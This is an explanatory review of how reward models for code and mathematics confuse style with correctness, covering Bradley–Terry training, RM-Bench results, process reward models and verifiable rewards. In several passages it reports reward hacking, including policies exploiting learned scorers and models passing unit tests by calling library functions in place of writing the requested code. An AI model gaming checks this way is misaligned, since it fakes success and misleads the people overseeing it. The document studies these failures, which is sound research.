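# Style and correctness in reward models for code and mathematics

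## Reward models, preference pairs, and what a score can track

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return a number, called the score or reward. Developers of large language models use these scores to train other models and to choose among their answers. The method became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a reward model learns to reproduce their comparisons. Developers now also apply it to programming and mathematics, where whether an answer is right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People who compare answers respond to length, layout and tone as well as content, and a score learned from their choices can reflect all of these.

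Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, including n. Here is a terse answer.

```python
def f(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

And here is a documented one.

```python
def sum_of_first_n_integers(n: int) -> int:
    """Return the sum of the integers from 1 to n, inclusive."""
    total = 0
    # Add each integer in turn, from 1 up to n
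    for current in range(1, n):
        total += current
    return total
```

For n = 5, the terse function returns 15, which is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5. The documented function has a clear name and a docstring that describes the right behaviour, but it returns 10 because Python's `range(1, n)` stops at n - 1, so the loop never adds the 5.

Semantic correctness means that code does what the task asked or, in mathematics, that a solution's steps and answer are valid. A style feature is any property that can change while correctness stays the same, such as length, Markdown formatting, comments, variable names or tone. For example, `f` still returns 15 if renamed, and the documented function still returns 10 without its comments.

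*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that sets style against correctness, gives a real example of such a pair. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer calls Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and therefore returns 14. Its longer versions add the false claim that `round` rounds halves away from zero, as the task requires. To anyone who doesn't know Python's rule, this claim looks like evidence of care.

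Style still matters, because somebody has to maintain the code and accurate comments help. Liu and colleagues list correctness, readability and verbosity as separate dimensions of what people want from an answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely a matter of style. In Lambert's example, a model fresh from pretraining is given a phrase about the US president in 2006 and rambles on through dates and web metadata, while a model with the later training gives two clean sentences. Using a single score for both style and correctness is a problem because a gain in presentation can then offset a loss in correctness.

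### What the score is for

The policy is the language model that developers train or sample, and whose answers the reward model scores. During training, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. If functions like the documented one outscore functions like the terse one, the policy will produce more functions like the documented one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without doing better at the intended task. Reward hacking requires no intent, because the optimiser adjusts the weights only according to the score.

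Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. A developer samples N answers to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This too can magnify a fault in the scorer. Suppose that one sampled answer in ten is polished but wrong, and that the reward model always ranks such an answer first. With eight samples, the chance that the selected answer is polished but wrong rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

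In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for code and used it first to train policies and then to choose among finished programs. This kind of selection is less common in practice than in research. Lambert notes that as of 2026, few openly documented recipes for reasoning models used a trained scorer to choose among parallel answers.

### Learning a score from pairs

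Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, which consist of two answers to one prompt, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the marks usually come from human annotators or a carefully prompted language model. For code, a program can supply them. Zhu and colleagues mark a solution as chosen if it passes every test for its problem and as rejected if it fails any. In each case the label records which answer is better but not why, so it doesn't distinguish a preference for the right algorithm from a preference for the neater layout.

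To build the scorer, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. They then fit that number with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one as

`P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)`, where `σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`,

and the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

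`loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)`.

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0, which gives a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.73 and a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

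The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley–Terry score is a learned preference signal and cannot serve as a probability that the answer is correct. Getting such a probability requires a separate calibration step.

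A reward model can also give correct and incorrect answers nearly the same score. Liu and colleagues show one model's scores for three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, scores 4.48. A copy made incorrect by changing that one word to "entanglement" scores 4.47. A wrong version with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scores 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the copy with the one-word error, while the longer wrong answer has about a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one. This single hand-picked example from general chat is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates what it would mean for a score to respond to the wrong property.

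### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a correct function and an incorrect one, and the correct function is longer in 90 of them. Always choosing the longer function would then be right 90% of the time, without reading either answer. Length is a shortcut in this dataset, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label represents.

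If a reward model adds a fixed bonus to the longer answer and ignores everything else, the best bonus is log 9, or about 2.2 points. This lowers the average loss from 0.69, the loss of a model that scores all answers alike, to 0.33, so length by itself removes more than half of the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the ten exceptional pairs, which have a loss of 2.3 each, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary pair. A model that can tell working code from broken code will lower the loss further, so training still pushes towards something better than length. Whether the model learns to make that distinction presumably depends on how much harder correctness is to detect than length. It also depends on the quality of the labels, because ten exceptions in a hundred may be hard to tell from annotator mistakes.

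An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. In fresh pairs from the same source, the longer answer would still be correct nine times out of ten, so the length rule would again score 90%. It would score zero on pairs where the correct answer is always the shorter one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, based their general account of shortcuts on this contrast between familiar and changed conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Their case is more extreme than the 100 pairs because location predicted the label perfectly,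 so no training example could have corrected the network.

Ninety in a hundred is also far higher than some real measurements. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. The margin can be modest, though. *PIKA* (2025) checked 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each and found that the answers a reward model chose were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest of the five won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, which leaves plenty of room for content to affect the choice.

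Other cues are narrower and stronger. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for telltale patterns in RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts and answers for testing reward models. In its mathematics data, one stock phrase offers to help solve the problem step by step but contains no mathematics. When the phrase appeared, it was in the chosen answer 86% of the time. The odds of being the chosen answer were about 23 times as high with the phrase as without it.

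A model does not necessarily use every pattern in the data, though. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on that phrase, but they did run such tests on ordinary text classifiers. They rewrote examples to remove the suspect feature while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's output changed. On a dataset of paired sentences, the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten suspect features, while RoBERTa, a related model, relied on only six of the ten. On film reviews, words such as "superb" strongly predicted a positive label, yet removing any one group of them shifted the prediction by less than one percentage point on average.

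The same idea applies to reward models. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one chosen property. A gap between their scores indicates that the property affects the score. Benchmarks of style bias also report hard accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores the correct answer above a wrong one that has a more favoured style.

### Other ways to score an answer

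An outcome reward model scores a whole answer. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the term in this broad sense, which includes the Bradley–Terry models described above. Lambert reserves it for models that are trained on answers individually labeled correct or incorrect and that predict at every token whether the answer will be correct. Under either definition, the training label applies to the whole answer and does not show where any error is.

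A process reward model scores each step of a solution, an idea that developed in work on mathematics. Lambert traces learned verifiers to the 2021 paper behind GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which trained models to predict whether a solution was correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps. They scored a full solution by multiplying the model's probabilities for its steps, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, and changing one of them to 0.2 gives 0.17. They scored steps partly because checking only the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning.

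An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers, without training it for that task. Its standards come from the prompt and its earlier training. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt with two instructions that are hard to follow together: consider depth and level of detail, and do not let length influence the verdict.

A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as unit tests, answer matching or a proof checker, rather than a learned score. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs the function on set inputs and, in the simplest scheme, gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Such a program cannot be flattered, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, but it works only for tasks that a program can check. A reward model for code does not run the code,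 and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may give high scores to plausible code with broken syntax, so they put a syntax check in front of theirs.

An incorrect program can also pass its tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and failing them as a much more reliable signal. For example, if the two summing functions are tested only on n = 0, both return 0 and earn the full reward. The documented function fails once a test for n = 5 is added.

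## The main views on why learned scores go wrong and what to do

Researchers broadly agree that a reward model can score a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one, but they disagree about the cause and therefore about the remedy. On the fluency view, learned scorers respond to how coherent an answer is and do not verify it. On the data view, the preference pairs are at fault, and better pairs should fix the problem. On the criteria view, the mistake is to combine several real qualities, including style, into one unnamed score. On the checking view, a developer who can run a check should use it as the reward instead of the learned scorer.

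### The fluency view

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, call current process reward models "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". They compare two kinds of edit. Rewording or padding a step preserves the reasoning, so the score should not change. Inserting an unfounded assumption, or attaching the solution to a different question, breaks the reasoning, so the score should drop sharply. In their tests, scores stayed stable under edits that preserved the reasoning, but the models detected edits that broke it only some of the time, and different models missed different ones. Tiwari and colleagues infer that each model has learned its own surface signs of valid reasoning.

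A scorer can be a fluency detector even if rewording barely changes its scores, because the reworded steps are still fluent. Such edits therefore cannot show how it scores an answer that is fluent but empty. Tiwari and colleagues trace the problem to local features. A step scorer responds to whether each step reads well or contains an error, while progress towards the answer is a property of the whole solution. A solution that asserts nothing has no wrong step, so a scorer built to find the first error has nothing to penalize.

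Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, reach a similar conclusion by altering the input piece by piece, including the question. They define the ideal reward as the probability that an answer y is correct given the question x:

`r*(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)`

The same solution can be right for one question and wrong for another, so the score should depend heavily on the question. In one set of experiments, deleting the question changed the scores little, while changing its numbers so that they contradicted the solution changed them much more. The researchers concluded that the scores depend on whether the parts of the input agree, not on whether the reasoning solves the problem.

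A less damning reading is that a scorer may recover most of the question from the solution alone, because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's figures and states what it is solving for. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that these models may rank answers better than they verify them. Ranking by coherence works when wrong answers tend to be incoherent, but it fails on a wrong answer that is coherent throughout, which is the case that matters most here.

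People who hold this view want to change what scorers learn and how developers test them. Xu and colleagues call for "causality-aware" reward models. Tiwari and colleagues propose training objectives that penalise high scores for fluent but wrong reasoning. They also propose doing a trial run of reinforcement learning before deployment and combining step scores with checks on the outcome.

### The data view

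A reward model learns to reproduce the distinctions in its labels. In CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues argue that poor labels held back earlier reward models for code. When a problem's tests cover few cases, some broken programs pass and enter the training data as chosen answers. Training then raises the scores of similar programs.

Zhu and colleagues start with problems that have verified tests, and they use all-or-nothing labels. An earlier recipe accepted programs that passed more than 80% of their tests, so some of its chosen programs had known failures. Zhu and colleagues also add mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer is code written for a different problem. That code may be tidy and even correct for its own task, so the reward model has to relate it to the prompt to score it low. They add these pairs for general robustness, but the pairs also partly address the complaint that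 scorers ignore the question.

In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) label mathematics solutions by comparing their final answers with a reference answer. The comparison program may mark 0.5 wrong when the reference answer is 1/2, which puts correct solutions among the rejected ones. They therefore rank the solutions with an existing reward model and take rejected ones from the bottom of the ranking, where mislabelled correct solutions should be rarer. The habitual style of any single language model is another source of error, so they collect solutions from 14 models and add some short, simple ones.

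If the diagnosis is right, the benefit is large. Good tests are scarce and expensive, but a reward model that has learned from them can score programs for problems that have no tests. It also returns a graded score instead of just pass or fail, and Zhu and colleagues credit this for much of their model's success as a training reward.

### The criteria view

Developers want more from code than correct output, so the reward models in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) score five criteria: functional correctness, execution efficiency, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. An instruction placed before the task specifies which criterion to apply.

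The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the instruction matters. Take the two functions for summing the integers up to n, one terse and correct, the other well documented and wrong. An annotator who judges correctness picks the terse function, and one who judges presentation picks the documented one. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both labels and no record of the criterion, the average loss for a score difference d is

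`−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)`,

which is lowest at d = 0. The best the reward model can do is to score the two functions equally, and it learns nothing about either quality. Once the criterion p is part of the input, the score becomes r(p, x, y), and the difference can favour the terse function for correctness and the documented one for presentation.

About two thirds of the training examples in *Themis* name exactly one criterion, while the rest list all five or none. Many of the pairs come from GitHub commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that alter one file for one purpose, and the code after the change is the chosen answer. The commit's purpose gives the reason for the preference, which an ordinary preference label doesn't include.

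On this view, a reward model that ignores style altogether fails to measure something its users want. Running the code does not solve this problem. Paul and colleagues point out that test-based rewards need self-contained programs, whereas most real code depends on other files and libraries, and a test that compares outputs does not measure readability.

Developers who name separate criteria must still decide how to combine them. Simply adding a readability score to a correctness score produces the single number that the separate criteria were meant to replace. Separate criteria protect correctness only if correctness takes priority, for instance if an incorrect program gets no reward for readability. Their value also depends on how people prompt the scorer. Paul and colleagues found that criteria prompts provide most of their benefit when they name one criterion and little when they list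 all five.

### The checking view

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains why the developers used verifiable rewards, computed by fixed rules, for mathematics and code instead of learned reward models. They had seen policies hack both outcome and process reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken substantial computing power and complicated the procedure.

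*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loss for this kind of training as

`loss = −E[verify(y, y*)] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)`.

Here y is the policy's answer, y* is the reference answer, and E is an average over questions and sampled answers. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Training from human feedback uses a learned score in place of `verify`. According to the guide, replacing that score with a fixed computation removes reward-model error entirely and leaves one way to fail, which is an incorrect answer that passes the check.

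*What Broke & Why* also makes a practical case for scoring with a program. A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no computing power to run, and developers who know the computation can work out what training is pushing the model towards. The paper advises making a task checkable wherever possible. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of DeepSeek's report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that progress depends more on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power than on large-scale human annotation. The verifier need not be perfect. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a check is good enough if optimising it improves the real task.

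### Where the views are compatible

DeepSeek's recipe draws on more than one view. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, its developers trained a reward model on preference pairs and kept the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths to limit length bias. Their first model, trained with rule-based rewards alone, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, they added a separate reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss of performance to make the reasoning more readable. This is close to the criteria view's recommendation to measure and reward style features separately. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, likewise treats learned preferences for readability as a complement to correctness rewards.

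The data view also needs checks, since its labels come from them. It adds the claim that a learned scorer can apply what it learns from those checks to problems without tests. A learned reward may even help prevent a policy from exploiting an imperfect check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifiable reward with a model that learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's answers. On a task where the policy could tamper with its own evaluation, the combination raised accuracy with very little reward hacking, although the paper warns that it will not always do so.

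Work on mathematical proofs, which answer matching cannot check, gives stronger evidence against the fluency view. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to find faults in proofs, with a further layer of verification to catch faults it has invented. If this verifier is as accurate as the paper reports, learned systems can detect more than fluency. That is compatible with the results of Tiwari and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, which concern particular scorers that return numbers without writing out the faults they find. But it is evidence against treating those results as a limit on all learned verification.

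Researchers therefore still disagree about how far to trust a learned score where no check exists, and about what happens to that score once a policy is trained against it.

### Five points that divide the views

1. Are the measured effects of style real, or do the tests produce them? A researcher who rewrites an answer to change its style may also change its content. A benchmark can also hide a weakness. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a scorer could do well by telling the two kinds of author apart. In *AceMath*, Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the very high accuracies reported there. If score gaps survive edits that change one property and nothing else, the fluency and data views both gain. If the gaps mostly vanish, there is less reason to correct for style,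 whatever other errors the scorers make.

2. Do the effects hold inside code and mathematics? Tiwari and colleagues suggest that process reward models for mathematics have largely overcome the length and style biases found in outcome reward models. Small style effects alongside missed logical errors would favour the fluency view, and would mean that balancing length or layout leaves the main problem untouched. Large style effects that shrink with better pairs would favour the data view. The criteria view would have the best explanation if a preference for tidy code disappeared whenever the prompt asked about correctness alone.

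3. Do verified pairs remove a shortcut or replace it with another? A test can establish that the chosen program works, but it does not make the two programs look alike. Zhu and colleagues take their pairs from a policy at different stages of its training, and its style may have changed as its accuracy rose. In *AceMath*, an existing reward model helps to select the pairs, so its preferences could pass into the new one. The data view predicts higher hard accuracy even on styles and authors absent from the training data. Gains that disappear on unfamiliar styles would point back to the fluency view.

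4. Do benchmark scores predict what happens in training? A benchmark uses fixed answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards whatever scores well. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that some verifiers with higher accuracy on fixed answers were easier to hack. The data and criteria views both rely partly on benchmark results, so they gain if the scorers that do best on benchmarks also produce the most accurate policies. If the two rankings diverge, the checking view gains, and so does the demand for trial runs of reinforcement learning.

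5. Are tests and answer checks complete enough? They can accept wrong work. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write custom low-level code for graphics processors and passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library functions instead. Checks can also reject correct work, a failure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves out when it names only one. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a rule may treat as different answers, and they found that such rejections become more common as policies grow stronger. The checking view can live with both kinds of error as long as training on the check keeps improving real correctness. If the errors come to limit progress, and a reward model trained on checked pairs does better than the checks themselves, the data view wins the point. Failures that no test of outputs could catch, such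 as code that works but that nobody can maintain, would favour the criteria view.

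## How to measure correctness and style separately

The usual test of a reward model pairs a right answer with a wrong one and counts how often the right one scores higher. This count measures error detection only if the two answers differ only in the error. The mathematics pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) don't meet this condition, because they pair correct solutions written by humans with incorrect ones written by a fine-tuned GPT-4.

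Accuracies on these pairs went above 95%. A preference for long answers can't explain this, because Liu and colleagues note in *AceMath* that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so such a preference would have lowered accuracy. The models may have found the errors or responded to some other mark of authorship, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH, a benchmark with no human-written solutions. GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution to each problem, and language models supply nine wrong ones. A scorer succeeds only if it ranks the correct solution above all nine. Kim and colleagues argue that testing against only one wrong solution invites hasty generalisation, since a scorer may catch one kind of mistake and miss another. Most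 reward models scored about 30% or less.

The two percentages are on different scales, though, since guessing gets 50% on a pair and 10% on a set of ten. As an illustration, if the scores of right and wrong solutions followed normal distributions with the same spread, a scorer that ranked the right solution higher in 95% of pairs would pick it out of ten about 77% of the time. A scorer that succeeded on 30% of the sets of ten would rank the right solution higher in about 73% of pairs. By this rough estimate, the new format lowers the score from 95% to 77%, and the change in solutions accounts for the remaining drop to 30%. It is unclear how much of that remaining drop is due to style, because RewardMATH changed the author of the right solution but also added wrong solutions from a range of models, some of which may be harder to detect.

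Some evidence suggests that RewardMATH measures mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families both as solvers of competition problems and as judges on RewardMATH, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores. However, larger models tend to do better at most tasks, and eight models from two families are too few to rule out model size as the explanation.

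### The nine comparisons in RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues released RM-Bench in October 2024. It holds authorship constant and varies style on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes several answers to each coding or mathematics problem. Liu and colleagues check the programs with unit tests and the mathematics solutions against known final answers. They keep one right and one wrong answer per problem and discard problems that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. This leaves 228 coding items and 529 mathematics items, each with an error that GPT-4o made on its own. For chat, they had to plant the errors, such as the wrong word in the answer about Schrödinger's cat, because no program can find errors there.

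GPT-4o's original answers, which are long and heavily formatted, are the first of three styles. GPT-4o then removes the Markdown but keeps the content to produce a detailed plain-text answer, and summarises that answer to produce a concise one. It does this for both right and wrong answers. The right mathematics solutions average 720, 500 and 319 tokens (word fragments) in the three styles, and the wrong ones average 720, 504 and 321, so average length is almost no help in telling right from wrong when the styles match.

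With three versions of each answer, every problem yields nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the right answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the wrong answer has the richer style. A scorer that always chose the richer style and guessed when styles matched would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. A scorer that ignored style would get the same accuracy on all three.

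Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so when a wrong program had the richer presentation, the model scored it above the right one about 69% of the time.

Those results are for models from 2024, and later models do much better. Zhu and colleagues report 91.8%, 85.5% and 67.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a successor in the same series. They trained that model further on pairs of programs checked by tests, and the resulting model, CodeScaler-8B, reaches 92.5%, 87.9% and 71.8%. Easy accuracy has barely moved since 2024, while Hard accuracy has risen by 25 points. However, in *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues warn that rising scores on standard benchmarks may partly reflect overfitting, which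 they test for by transforming the inputs in ways that should not change the ranking.

Hard accuracy is also misleading on its own. One model in the 2024 study, trained on the Nectar preference dataset, scored 63.6% on the Hard mathematics comparisons, more than twice the score of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but 47.8% on Normal and 32.1% on Easy. It could not tell right solutions from wrong ones. It did better on Hard because it favoured plain answers, and the plain answer is always the right one in those comparisons.

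### Estimating a weight for each

A simple model turns these accuracies into separate estimates for correctness and style. It is an illustration rather than part of RM-Bench. Suppose that

`score = a · correctness + b · style + noise`,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a richer style adds one unit of style. Measure everything in units of the noise in the difference between two scores, and let that noise follow a normal curve. The right answer then leads by a + b on Easy comparisons, by a on Normal ones and by a − b on Hard ones, before noise. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z, the model implies

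`Easy = Φ(a + b)`, `Normal = Φ(a)`, `Hard = Φ(a − b)`.

Easy and Hard accuracy are enough to solve for both weights:

`a = ½ [Φ⁻¹(Easy) + Φ⁻¹(Hard)]`, `b = ½ [Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard)]`.

For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is 1.227 and Φ⁻¹(0.466) is −0.085. This gives a = 0.57 and b = 0.66, so the style gap in a typical comparison moves the score about 1.15 times as much as the difference between right and wrong. The calculation did not use normal accuracy, so it can serve as a check. The formula gives a normal accuracy of Φ(0.57), or 71.6%, and the measured figure is 74.7%.

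The accuracies for the same calculation on four more models come from Zhu and colleagues. AceCodeRM-7B is an earlier reward model for code, and the Skywork V2 models differ only in their number of parameters.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | a (correctness) | b (style) | b / a | Predicted Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 71.6 |
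| AceCodeRM-7B | 79.9 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 71.7 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 92.8 | 82.3 | 54.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 78.4 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 91.8 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 82.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 92.5 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 84.3 |

The predictions for Normal accuracy are all about three or four points too low. This consistent error suggests that the model leaves something out, possibly that the effect of style varies from answer to answer. Such variation adds noise when the two styles differ but not when they match, so Normal comparisons would be less noisy than the model assumes. It would also shrink the estimates of a and b by the same factor without changing their ratio, so the ratio is safer to report.

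The table also shows that models with different correctness and style weights can reach similar Hard accuracies. AceCodeRM-7B has the same correctness weight as the 2024 Skywork model, and its Hard accuracy is nearly 16 points higher only because its style weight is less than half as large. CodeScaler-8B has a larger correctness weight and a smaller style weight than the Skywork V2 model of the same size. The larger correctness weight accounts for about two thirds of its gain on Hard comparisons, measured in the units of the model that defines these weights.

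A correction aimed at bias can work almost entirely by reducing a reward model's reliance on style, without making it better at finding errors. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a reward model after giving some preference pairs more weight and others less. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. According to the formulas, the style weight fell from 0.67 to 0.23 and the correctness weight fell from 0.48 to 0.40.

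One way to measure correctness and style separately is to use a reward model that scores each one. Liu and colleagues tried this with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain, and the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. This is some evidence against the criteria view, since naming a criterion did not by itself make the model good at judging it. However, the result concerns only one model from 2024.

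### What the averages hide

All the figures in the table are averages over four very different domains (chat, code, mathematics and safety). The 46.6% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B combines 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code with about 93% in safety, where a refusal and a harmful reply are easy to tell apart. Without safety, the average would be 31%. Average gains can also hide differences between domains. Wang and colleagues' overall gain of 14.2 points on Hard includes a gain of 36 points in chat, while Hard accuracy in code rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

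Separate estimates for mathematics and code look quite different from the overall one:

| Reward model and domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | a (correctness) | b (style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, mathematics | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
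| InternLM2-20B-Reward, code | 76.3 | 56.6 | 37.1 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

For the Skywork model, style weighs about three times as much as correctness in mathematics and six times as much in code. The ratio is higher in code because the correctness weight is close to zero, even though the style weight is also lower than in mathematics. When styles are matched, the model picks the working program only 57% of the time. The small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. If Hard accuracy in code were three points higher or lower, roughly one standard error for 228 problems, the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 12.

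InternLM2-20B-Reward, another openly released model from the same period, shows no measurable style effect in mathematics but a large one in code. Learned scorers therefore don't have to prefer rich presentation, and a model that shows no style effect in one domain may still show one in the other. The newer scores for CodeScaler-8B need the same care, because Zhu and colleagues report its average accuracy in code (76.9%) and its Hard accuracy over all domains, but not its Hard accuracy in code. These scores don't show whether its ratio of 0.43 holds in code.

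The amount of style that RM-Bench varies depends on the domain. The Markdown version of the correct answer is about ten times as long as the concise version in chat, 2.3 times as long in mathematics and 1.3 times as long in code. The style weight b is measured over these gaps, so it can be small in code either because the model is insensitive to style or because the test changed so little of the answer.

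### Limits of the benchmark

RM-Bench covers length and Markdown, which leaves out much of what distinguishes one program's style from another's. In the rounding function, the coding example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the plainer versions drop both the numbered list and the code comments but keep the same variable names. A score gap between these versions could come from the Markdown or the comments, and comparing them can't show the effect of variable names. Liu and colleagues mention two other features that the benchmark leaves out. One of their models strongly preferred answers that contained only code, and stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also affect scores.

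The concise version of a mathematics solution can omit a step that the argument needs. A reward model may then give it a lower score because of the missing step, but the calculation above would count the difference as style. This matters less for code, as long as the rewriting model shortens only the explanation and leaves the program unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models that do well on these comparisons are better to train with. They used four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and four policies that other researchers had trained with them from the same starting model. They compared the reward models' accuracies on RM-Bench with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, which means that a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 7% of the time if there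 were no relationship. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21. The p-values for the two benchmarks suggest that each correlation was calculated from only twelve points, four models in three areas. With so few points, the difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be chance.

They also used Hard accuracy as the predictor in mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy in code, reasoning that policies write code answers in a fairly uniform style. That reason is sensible, but choosing the measure separately for each domain makes it easier to get a high correlation. Kim, Kang and colleagues later reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing benchmarks generally correlate only weakly with the performance of trained policies.

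### Why one rewrite is not enough

Another weakness of RM-Bench is how it makes its three styles. The Markdown version is GPT-4o's original answer, the plain version has been rewritten once, and the concise version has been rewritten twice. Any other effect of rewriting, such as smoother wording or a lost detail, is therefore confounded with style. This affects the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, but not Normal accuracy, because there both answers in a comparison have been rewritten the same number of times.

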